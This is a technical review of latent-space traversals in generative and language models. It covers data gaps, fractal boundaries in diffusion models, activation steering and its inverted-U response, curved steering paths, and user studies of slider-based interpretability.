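| Share of discs with a radius not in the data | Width of the crossing | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 24% | 0.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 0.0025 | 1,200 |

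When the data form two separate groups of equal size, a decoder that covers both can't change its output gradually and still produce only outputs that resemble the data. A decoder that generates only one of the groups can do both, but it misses half the data.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that adding latent dimensions doesn't help any model that turns normally distributed noise into outputs in a single pass, such as a VAE or a GAN. Their proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that of all the ways to cut a normal distribution into two parts of given sizes, a flat cut has the least probability along it. One latent dimension is enough to make a flat cut.

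For two equally common groups, each normally distributed with standard deviation σ and with centres a distance d apart, they show that an exact fit requires

$$L \ge \sigma\, e^{d^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

With σ = 1, the bound is 7.4 for d = 4, 90 for d = 6 and 2,981 for d = 8. Salmona and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 numbers from two such groups centred on −10 and 10. The bound is then about 5 × 10²¹, far beyond any trained network, so neither single-pass model could reproduce the data accurately. The VAE generated many numbers between the groups. The GAN, whose generator was much steeper, generated few in between but missed parts of the groups. When the researchers limited the generator's Lipschitz constant to 1 with a standard technique, the GAN generated numbers from only one group.

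The third model, a diffusion model, reproduced both groups without filling the gap. It applies its network many times, so the whole process can be very steep even if each pass is fairly gentle.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, reach a similar conclusion for GANs by proving an upper limit on precision, the share of outputs that could belong to the real data. For two groups 3 apart and a Lipschitz constant of 5, the limit is about 77%, close to the 76% implied by the table above. It falls towards zero as the number of groups grows. In experiments with simple artificial data, the generator's Jacobian was largest where the outputs lay between groups. They therefore discard outputs made where the Jacobian is very large, which also improved the samples of large image generators such as BigGAN.

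It is less clear how often real data have such gaps. Tanielian and colleagues expect them in handwritten digits, because people designed the symbols to be easy to tell apart. But Salmona and colleagues found that real 3s and 7s did not form strongly separated groups when compared using a distance better suited to handwriting than pixel differences. They leave open whether natural images have such gaps, and suggest that the success of GANs on celebrity faces may mean there are no wide gaps in the face data.

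Steepness can be informative where the gaps are real. In *Quasi Monte Carlo Methods Enable Extremely Low-Dimensional Deep Generative Models*, Martinez and Williams (2026) train decoders with two latent dimensions and no encoder. They spread points evenly over the latent space and adjust the decoder so that it assigns the training examples a high probability on average over these points. Two dimensions are few enough that they can calculate the size of the decoder's Jacobian everywhere and draw it as a map.

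For handwritten digits, the map showed ridges along the borders between different digits, where few codes fell. Martinez and Williams also mapped the calls of Mongolian gerbils, and scientists don't yet know how many types of these there are. Ridges separated low-, middle- and high-frequency calls, but many finer groups had no clear ridge between them, and traversals often passed smoothly from one to another. Martinez and Williams tentatively conclude that gerbils have a few broad kinds of call and that many of the finer types lie along a spectrum. A model trained to remove every jump could have hidden this distinction.

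The comparison map was based on pictures of simple objects that vary in six factors, five of them continuous. It had no sharp ridges, which suggests that the method doesn't create false borders. However, the sixth factor, the object's shape, has four separate values and left no sharp ridge either. Shape probably changes too few pixels to stand out when only two dimensions represent all six factors. A ridge is therefore stronger evidence of a gap than a missing ridge is of continuity.

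To check whether a jump comes from a gap in the data, one can search the data for examples with the values the traversal skips. If there are plenty, the jump needs another explanation. If there are none, the decoder has represented its training data correctly, but the data may still misrepresent the world. For example, Newson and colleagues removed medium-sized discs from their training set. A decoder that jumped over those sizes would match the remaining pictures but give a user the wrong idea about discs.

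A gap can also produce a hole. The major and harmonic minor scales differ in two notes, so a decoder that changes one note before the other passes through a melody that fits neither scale. This could explain some of the blank points in Pati and Lerch's plots. Placing the codes better would shrink such a hole but not eliminate it.

### Sharp boundaries in diffusion models

A diffusion model's random starting noise can serve as a latent vector, and a deterministic procedure always turns the same noise into the same image. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) mapped parts of this latent space for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

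For each of three sets of three random noise vectors, they generated 60,000 images from mixtures of the vectors, all with the same vague prompt for a detailed, high-quality picture. They compared the images' content using CLIP, a network that assigns similar vectors to images and captions with similar meanings. From these comparisons they estimated the Fisher metric, which measures how quickly the distribution of outputs changes as the latent vector moves.

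The space divided into regions that Lobashev and colleagues call phases, by analogy with ice and water. Inside a phase, the images changed gradually and the shortest paths were nearly straight. At the boundaries, the metric changed abruptly. One boundary separated mountains from lions. Even when neighbouring images were only 0.00001 apart in their mixing proportions, mountains and lions alternated in an irregular pattern rather than changing gradually from one to the other. Similar patterns appeared at every magnification down to about 0.00000001, the limit of the computer's 16-bit numbers. Lobashev and colleagues describe the boundary as fractal and say that the Lipschitz constant diverges there.

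"Divergent" is probably too strong if taken literally. A procedure with 50 steps, each of limited steepness, has limited steepness overall, though the limit can be enormous. If every step multiplied a small difference by 1.5, 50 steps would multiply it by about 640 million, and a difference of 0.00000001 would grow to more than 6. Rounding may also contribute to the finest patterns. In the 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If the noise vectors are in that format, a change of 0.00001 leaves most entries unchanged and moves a few by a whole rounding step. Either way, a user can't reliably choose the lion by any practical adjustment.

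Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) found in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* that an image stays ambiguous early in generation and then takes on a class within a narrow range of noise levels. This helps explain how a tiny difference can matter so much. Two nearly identical starting vectors can lead to different classes, and the remaining steps then carry the samples further apart.

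The explanation that Lobashev and colleagues propose leads back to gaps in the data. They consider a diffusion model whose data form two narrow groups, centred on −1 and 1 with standard deviation σ. At the midpoint, near the end of generation, two neighbouring paths separate at the rate

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1-\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

where β is now the speed at which the model adds or removes noise. The rate is 6.5β for σ = 0.5 and about 4,950β for σ = 0.1, and it grows without limit as the groups get narrower. So a sudden switch from mountain to lion may be faithful to a world with few pictures halfway between them. But this model has a single clean boundary at zero. It explains why the change is steep and leaves the fractal shape unexplained.

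The boundary also depends on how one compares the images. A network that worked from pixels instead of meaning could recover the exact mixing proportions from an image, and the map based on it was smooth everywhere. The CLIP-based map also became smooth when the researchers added a little random noise during generation. Near the boundary, the same starting vector could then give a lion on one run and a mountain on the next, so the probability of a lion changed gradually while each picture still showed one or the other.

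CLIP may add some unevenness. *ELROND* (2026) gradually changed a prompt from "Person" to "Old person" in another diffusion model, and the path looked smooth in the images but was strongly curved in CLIP's space. This curvature could distort distances within a phase, but it can't explain a visible switch between a mountain and a lion.

The new method's paths between images were barely shorter than straight lines, with an average perceptual length of 3.12 compared with 3.17, a difference well within the variation between paths. The direction of a traversal may matter more than the shape of its path. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) describes how, in FLUX.1, another image generator, most small changes to the starting noise barely affect the meaning, while changes in a few directions affect it strongly. A traversal in a random direction may therefore look smooth but be little evidence of what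 happens in the directions a user cares about.

Repeated magnification distinguishes this kind of boundary from an ordinary steep crossing. The disc example has a single crossing, which becomes a gradual climb once the steps are fine enough. At a boundary like the one between mountains and lions, finer steps keep revealing new switches back and forth.

### Unusual prompts

A model may also become less stable when prompted for something rare in its training data. *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) tested this with pairs of prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. The prompts in each pair described the same subject in similar ways, but one added an anomaly, such as a chicken with teeth or a flying penguin. Both used the same random starting noise.

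For each image, Liang and colleagues found the latent direction that changes the output most and measured how fast that direction turns as the latent vector moves, which they call local complexity. They also measured how much fine detail appears in the change along that direction. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.41 for normal prompts and 0.08 for anomalous ones. In FLUX.1, the correlation fell by 40%. They conclude that the curvature of the space normally helps to encode detail, and that under anomalous prompts the model wastes it on reconciling contradictory demands.

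That result concerns curvature at single points. A second experiment is closer to a traversal. The researchers moved between two random noise vectors in 20 equal steps, once with each prompt, and measured how far the final latent vector moved at each step:

| Measure | Normal prompt | Anomalous prompt | Average ratio | Share of pairs in which the anomalous prompt gave the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
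| Length of the whole path | 5.37 | 6.24 | 1.18 | – |
| 95th percentile of the steps | 0.453 | 0.496 | 1.12 | 68% |
| Largest step | 0.530 | 0.568 | 1.11 | 57% |

An abrupt change is a step that is large compared with the steps around it. The paper interprets the larger steps under anomalous prompts as abrupt transitions, but all the steps grew, and going by the figures in the table, the largest fell from about 2.0 times the mean step to 1.8 times. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of more jumps, though it is decent evidence that the whole path gets longer and less direct, since the distance between its ends grew by only about 4%. The distances are also between latent vectors, before a decoder turns them into pictures, so they don't show what a viewer would notice.

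The curvature result has a similar difficulty. Liang and colleagues tested whether their measures could pick out anomalous images. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random anomalous image above a random normal one, so chance is 0.5. Local complexity scored 0.43, which doesn't fit the paper's description of extreme curvature under anomalous prompts. Dividing it by the amount of fine detail raised the score to 0.82. Another measure, of how much the model expands small latent regions, scored 0.20. They count this as a failure, but the measure would score 0.80 if lower values were treated as more anomalous, so it is still useful.

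They also found that some strange prompts, such as water flowing upwards, often produced ordinary pictures, and the geometry then remained stable. The instability accompanies images that turn out anomalous, so it is best to test for it with the prompts that users will write. Running the same latent path under an ordinary prompt and a strange one shows whether a jump is general to the latent space or specific to one prompt.

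### Which jumps count against interpretability

When someone finds a jump, these observations help to identify its cause:

| Cause | Outputs at finer steps | Other attributes | Real examples with the skipped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | Invalid over a whole stretch | Often unreadable | May exist, but their codes are elsewhere |
| Another factor | Valid on both sides | At least one jumps | Usually exist |
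| Gap in the data | One short, steep crossing | May jump too, if the groups differ in them | Few or none |
| Sharp boundary in the generator | Repeated switching | Often many jump at once | Often few |

Holes count most clearly against a latent space, at least if they lie where users will go. A person can't predict the output inside a hole or get the one they want, even if they know the outputs on both sides.

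If moving a slider labelled "size" also causes a jump in shape, that is evidence against the label. The space may still be well organised, and the slider badly chosen, if another direction changes size alone. If every direction that changes size also changes shape at some point, the space itself is poorly organised.

If the data has a gap, the jump alone is not a reason to call the space poorly interpretable. Like the step decoder, the slider is easy to predict, and its jump accurately reflects the gap. The missing sizes do limit the user's control, but that is a flaw in the data unless it included medium-sized discs that the model could have learned from.

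The effect of a boundary inside a generator on interpretability depends on whether a person can learn where the boundary is. Repeating the traversal from many starting points would test this. In the example of the disc that becomes a square, the jump moves with the starting point but always occurs at z₁ = 1 − z₂, so a user who knows z₂ can predict it. A user has no such rule for a fractal boundary at the scale where the switching happens, so the boundary counts against interpretability there, even if the two phases correspond to a real gap between lions and mountains. The same space can still be easy to use well inside either phase.

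Penalising every jump can therefore make a model worse. Reducing the disc decoder's Lipschitz constant from 120 to 5 would make its traversal look much smoother, but the share of discs with sizes that never occur in the data would rise from 1% to 24%.

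## Traversals inside language models

A common way to change a language model's behaviour is to move its internal activations along a straight line while it runs. This method, called steering, is a traversal with text as its output. Unlike a disc decoder with one slider, a language model has an activation space with thousands of dimensions, so a straight line can leave the region the model normally uses. The output may then change abruptly even if the space is well organised.

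### Steering step by step

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse the usual procedure:

1. Collect texts that show a property, such as joy, and texts that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model and average the activations of each set at one layer.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the steering vector, v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. Give the model a new prompt and add a multiple of v to its activation h at that layer:

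$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

5. Vary α, the steering strength, and measure the behaviour each time.

The prompt sets the starting point, and the layers after the chosen one act as the decoder. A negative α pushes away from the property.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) applied this to questions with two possible answers. For example, one question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun recorded the activations for each question once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one. The difference between the two, averaged over 250 such questions, is a steering vector for short-sightedness. The attribute m is the logit of the short-sighted answer minus the logit of the patient one, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. If m is positive,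 the model prefers the short-sighted answer.

### Steerability is a slope

Braun averaged m over 500 new questions at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the seven averages. Steerability is the slope of that line:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)(m_k - \bar m)}{\sum_k (\alpha_k - \bar\alpha)^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_k \alpha_k m_k$$

The short form on the right holds because these seven strengths average 0 and their squares add up to 7. Here are three invented responses:

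| Strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Bent | −7.5 | −4 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Rise and fall | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bent response follows 2α − 2α². It peaks at a strength of 0.5, and at 1.5 the model shows less of the behaviour than it does without steering. Yet its steerability equals that of the straight response, because the −2α² term has the same value at α and −α and so doesn't affect the slope.

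As in the disc examples, averaging can hide starting points that respond in the opposite direction. Braun therefore also reports the share of "anti-steerable" questions, on which steering lowers m. Braun calculates this share by comparing m at one steering strength with m without steering, so it doesn't show the shape of the response either.

### The inverted U

The shape of a traversal matters more when steering is stronger. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours included talking like a pirate, personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and imitations of public figures. The language model GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait, how coherent it was and how relevant it was to the question.

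The trait score rose at small strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large strengths. For most personas, a line fitted to the trait scores sloped downwards, so someone who saw only the slope might think the vector pointed the wrong way.

The best strength also depended on how the researchers had built the vector. For a vegan persona, the best strength was higher when they used more example texts. Strengths therefore can't be compared directly between vectors, even when both are set to 5.

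The trait may not disappear at high strengths. Coherence was close to zero in that range, and a judge can't recognise an answer as a pirate's if it is too garbled to read. The trait score probably reflects both a stronger push towards the trait and a loss of the sentences needed to express it.

### Why some words rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive response curves for a simplified language model. Every context has its own freely adjustable activation vector, one matrix turns that vector into logits, and each concept is a separate set of tokens. They also assume that training has been perfect. The steered probability of a token z then works out as

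$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

M(z) is the token's log-odds: its average log-probability after the texts with the property, minus its average log-probability after the texts without it. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \ln p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\, M(z')$$

A token's probability rises while its log-odds are above the current average and falls once they are below it. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so this average keeps rising. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise to a peak and then fall. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, whose probabilities keep rising, and those with the lowest, whose probabilities keep falling.

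Suppose that a model can answer with one of four words and that someone steers it towards joy. The table gives the probabilities in per cent:

| Word | Log-odds | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 3 | 1 | 14 | 43 | 69 | 86 |
| glad | 2 | 9 | 46 | 52 | 31 | 14 |
| fine | 0 | 40 | 28 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| sad | −1 | 50 | 13 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| joyful or glad | – | 10 | 60 | 95 | 99.6 | 99.98 |

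The probability of a joyful word rises at every step, but the probability of "glad" rises and then falls. So the traversal is monotonic for the concept but not for every word in it. The probability of "fine", a word outside the concept, also rises slightly at first, peaking at just under 42% at a strength of about 0.27. The theory also predicts this order, in which words outside the concept peak before words inside it.

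Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. At each strength, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and a judge model checked each answer for the concept. The share of answers with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as predicted. In some exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the answers degenerated.

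They also prove that steering makes their simplified model worse at predicting its training text, by an amount that grows with α² near zero. On a million tokens of web text, real models showed the same U-shaped error curve near zero, but the error levelled off at large strengths. The error levels off because a real model rescales its activations before using them. Once αv is much larger than the rest of the activation, only the direction of v matters, and the model gives the same output probabilities for every prompt.

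This theory is compatible with the inverted U. A text that repeats "joyful" fifty times contains many joyful words, but it is a poor answer, so a judge scoring the whole answer may mark it down. The same steering can therefore change one attribute monotonically but not another.

### Which vectors steer reliably

Braun looked for properties of the activations that predict steerability, using 36 sets of questions and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the steering vector.

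Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 data sets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two average activations, and each trace in the denominator is the total variance of one group. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 2. If each group has a variance of 8 instead, the ratio is 0.25. The correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76.

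Part of that correlation could come from the vector's length. Steerability is the change in behaviour per multiple of v, so unless v is rescaled, a longer vector tends to have a steeper slope as well as a higher ratio. But length can't be the whole explanation, because agreement in direction doesn't depend on length, and its correlation with steerability was between 0.63 and 0.82 in the individual models.

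Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the separation of their positive and negative examples and the trait score. Their measure of separation didn't account for the scatter within each group, and they scored whole answers over a wide range of steering strengths. The signal-to-noise ratio may therefore predict how a push affects a choice between two answers, but not whether strong steering produces good text.

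Braun may often be right that steering fails when a straight direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour, but unreliable steering isn't enough to show this. Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations in which the concept was a straight direction by construction. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector recovered that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A steering vector can therefore be bad because the examples were noisy, even if the concept is a straight direction.

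### Dates, heights and plain numbers

Numeric properties have a known order, which makes them a good test of monotonic steering. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used regression to find directions in Llama 2 13B that predict a property of a person or place from its activations. They then moved the activations along each direction and compared the size of the move with the number in the model's answer. The correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.90 for the year in which someone started work. These trends are strong, but a correlation below 1 leaves room for reversals. Moving along the population direction gave a range of plausible populations, but the largest was closer to the population of a planet than that of a town.

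They also measured side effects, such as whether moving along the birth-year direction changed a person's year of death. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born a century later should usually die later too.

Later studies of plain numbers suggest that size is only part of what models represent. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear formula recovered the logarithm of a number almost perfectly from the activations of Mistral 7B, whether the number was in decimal or scientific notation. In another test, the formula explained only 51% of the variation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) concludes that the scale is logarithmic overall but nearly linear over short ranges. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 11 is about ten times as long as the step from 100 to 101, so the representation is monotonic in size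 but unevenly spaced.

Models also represent numbers in repeating patterns. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in several types of language model. A coordinate with a period of 10 goes through a full cycle between 12 and 22, so it would fail a test for monotonic traversal even though it carries information about the last digit. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found equivalent wave-like patterns across model families and showed that strengthening them could reduce arithmetic errors. Because these patterns are useful to the model, removing them to make every coordinate monotonic could harm its performance.

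The result of a traversal in a language model also depends on its starting point. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math kept numbers in order but used different regions of the space for different tasks. A direction fitted on counting questions may therefore need to be retested on multiplication.

### Straight and curved paths through the week

A straight direction can't put the days of the week in order, because they form a loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, therefore compared straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B:

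1. They asked the model 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at a late layer, where the model was about to answer.
2. They kept the 64 directions in which these activations varied most.
3. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day.
4. They fitted a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through the seven points.
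5. They moved the activation from one day's point to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the probability of each day.

They did the same for the months of the year, and used open curves for the letters C to Z and for ages from 10 to 100. At each step, they averaged the results over 16 prompts.

Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one day to the next, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single day, month, letter or age.

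### From Tuesday to Friday

A small invented model shows how such a jump can arise. Each day's average has two parts. One is its position on a circle of radius 1, with the days in order. The other has length 1 and points in a direction unique to that day. The model takes the dot product s of the current activation and each day's average, and gives that day a probability proportional to e^(3s). Halfway between two neighbouring days, the curve stays on the circle and has half of each of those two days' own parts.

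These are the probabilities in per cent on the way from Tuesday to Friday:

| Share of the path | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: Tuesday | 97 | 75 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Straight: Wednesday | 2 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Straight: Thursday | 0 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Straight: Friday | 0 | 4 | 33 | 75 | 97 |
| Curved: Tuesday | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved: Wednesday | 2 | 97 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
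| Curved: Thursday | 0 | 2 | 48 | 97 | 2 |
| Curved: Friday | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 |

Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the activation contains half of the component specific to Tuesday and half of the one specific to Friday, but none of those specific to Wednesday or Thursday. The circular components mostly cancel because Tuesday and Friday are almost opposite each other on the circle. Wednesday and Thursday each never exceed about 12% probability, and the most likely answer switches directly from Tuesday to Friday.

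A circle alone wouldn't cause this jump. Without the parts specific to each day, the straight line would still pass through Wednesday and Thursday in order, but they would take up only the middle 29% of the line, compared with two thirds of the curve. The parts that cause the jump also help the model tell the days apart, so the jump isn't a sign that it represents them badly.

### How good is the evidence for the curve?

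Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities and checked whether distances in the activations matched distances along this output curve. They also gave each steering path an "energy", which is low when its outputs stay close to the output curve. At each of the 50 points, they compared the output p with the nearest natural output q:

$$-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

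The energy is the sum of these 50 distances.

| Concept | Distance correlation, curved | Distance correlation, straight | Energy, curved | Energy, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths do better on every measure, and their energy is lower by a factor of 2.8 on average. Energy measures how far each output is from those the model normally gives, so a path that jumped from Tuesday to Friday could still have an energy near zero if each output looked natural. For weekdays, even the straight path's energy is only 0.019 per point, which corresponds to an overlap of about 98% with a natural output. The evidence for jumps is the recorded sequence of probabilities, and the higher energy shows that outputs on the straight path were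 also less natural.

The two methods differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in the shape of the path. Straight steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only the part in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. This could explain some of the difference in energy. Running the straight path within the same 64 directions would be a fairer comparison.

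The curve succeeds partly by construction, because it has to pass through the average activation for Wednesday between Tuesday and Thursday, and the model would be expected to answer "Wednesday" there. The model's behaviour between the averages is more informative, since the fitting doesn't ensure a gradual change.

An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues avoids much of this problem by working in the opposite direction. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search used no information about the activation curve, but the path bent towards it. On a measure of closeness to the curve, where 1 is a perfect match, the path for weekdays scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was much looser for ages, where the path scored 0.47 and the straight line 0.24.

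Similar results in other settings make it less likely that the curve is specific to calendar words. In one experiment, the model processed long sequences of ordinary nouns that followed a random walk on a hidden 5 × 5 grid. Curved steering could then change the row while leaving the column almost unchanged, or vice versa. In a small video model of a car in a valley, straight paths produced a blurred car that suddenly appeared at its destination, while curved paths moved the car smoothly up the hill.

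### A curve for averages and spreads

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a different failure on straight paths. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that distribution. The activations for distributions with means between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100 lay along a curve.

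The researchers then steered from a mean of 300 towards 700. On the straight path, the output had a much larger spread by the time its mean reached 500. On the curved path, the spread stayed close to 100. A plain half-and-half mixture of the two end distributions shows why blending is a problem. Its mean is 500, but its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} \approx 224$$

Someone who checked only the mean would see a smooth, rising traversal and miss the change in spread. Straight steering moved two attributes together, which is a failure of disentanglement but not necessarily a jump.

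But a wide spread can be natural. When the list switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover, which is a reasonable response to surprising evidence. Whether an intermediate state counts as a mistake therefore depends on the intended change. The fixed-spread curve is right for someone who wants a confident prediction around 500, but the model doesn't follow that curve when it adjusts to a switch between 300 and 700.

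### Curves without a known order

Raval, Song and colleagues (*Curveball Steering*, 2026) tried curved steering on behaviours with no obvious sequence of values, such as power-seeking and humour. Their method requires two groups of examples, but not an ordered list of values. It maps the activations into a new space through a polynomial formula, takes a straight step there from one group's average towards the other's, and maps the result back, so the step follows a curve in the original space.

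They compared the largest effects of straight and curved steering in two small models. The figures for power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the matching answer. The other figures are increases in a judge's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved |
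|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

Across four multiple-choice behaviours, curved steering won seven of eight comparisons. On four free-text traits, it won three, tied one and lost four, so the results don't support the paper's description of a consistent advantage. The comparisons measure the size of the effect, so they don't show whether a behaviour changes gradually or in order along the curve.

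Raval and colleagues argue that the activation spaces are curved because distances along their fitted geometry differ from straight-line distances. But they measure the straight lines in the latent space of a VAE trained on the activations, where the scale is partly arbitrary. If the VAE's decoder stretched every distance by a factor of 3, the ratio of the two distances would be 3 everywhere, even in a flat space. A ratio other than 1 is therefore not enough to show curvature.

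### Bad representation or wrong path

If the output jumps along a straight path, the model may represent the concept badly, or the path may leave the region where the model represents it well. The second explanation is better for weekdays, because the same activations allow an ordered traversal, distances along the activation curve match distances in the outputs, and a search that started from a straight line moved towards the curve.

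However, the existence of an ordered path is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who already knows the values can draw a curve through almost any set of points in the right order. For example, the encoder that gave discs scrambled codes also has such a path, which visits its codes in order of increasing radius.

An ordered traversal is therefore weaker evidence about a model if researchers supplied some of the order. Wurgaft and colleagues needed the correct answers to group the activations for every concept. For weekdays and months, they derived the order along the curve from the positions of the group averages, so the order is a finding about the model. For letters and ages, they supplied the true order. A stricter test for ages would fit the curve to even ages only and check whether the model gives the odd ages at the right places between them.

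Many behaviours that people want to steer have no such list of values. Wurgaft and colleagues give refusal, flattery and persuasion as examples for future work, and note that their method relies on knowing how a concept's values relate to one another. If a model's answers change abruptly along a straight path towards flattery, no one yet has an independent ordering of flattering answers that could be used to fit a better curve.

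## Whether people understand such spaces better

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from programs that measure outputs. Tests with people are needed to show whether they understand a smooth or monotonic latent space better, and these are much rarer. The clearest results concern disentanglement, and there is less evidence on smoothness.

### Rebuilding a target with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people this task:

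1. A program draws two random latent vectors and decodes both. One output is the starting point and the other is the target.
2. The participant sees both outputs, a slider for each latent dimension, and a percentage for how well the outputs agree.
3. The participant moves the sliders until the agreement reaches 90% (75% for handwritten digits).
4. After 30 seconds of trying (45 for digits), the participant may give up and move on.

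The researchers recorded the share of targets people reached, the time they took, how far they moved the sliders, the total error over each attempt, and a difficulty rating from 1 to 7. They expected people who understood the sliders to reach targets more often and more directly.

They began with two artificial data sets, each with five known factors. One contained pictures of simple shapes, and the other curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. For each, they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a decoder whose five sliders were the true factors. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty of them did interactive reconstruction, 15 per data set, and everyone worked with all three models.

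| Data | Model | Disentanglement score (maximum 1) | Targets reached | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People reached far more targets with the true factors than with the plain autoencoder, and the difference remained significant after correction for 435 statistical tests. The VAE fell between the two, but that ranking is less certain. Even with the true factors, people missed a quarter of the shape targets, so perfect disentanglement didn't make the task easy.

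### Judging one slider at a time

For each question, the other 60 people saw an output and had to say whether its value on one latent dimension was low, medium or high. Half of them could refer to traversals of that dimension, and half could refer to example outputs sorted into the three levels.

This task separated the models poorly. With sorted examples of shapes, people were right 75% of the time for the true factors and 61% for the plain autoencoder, but with curves they were right 65% of the time for the true factors and 81% for the autoencoder. Guessing would give 33%. None of the differences was significant after the correction.

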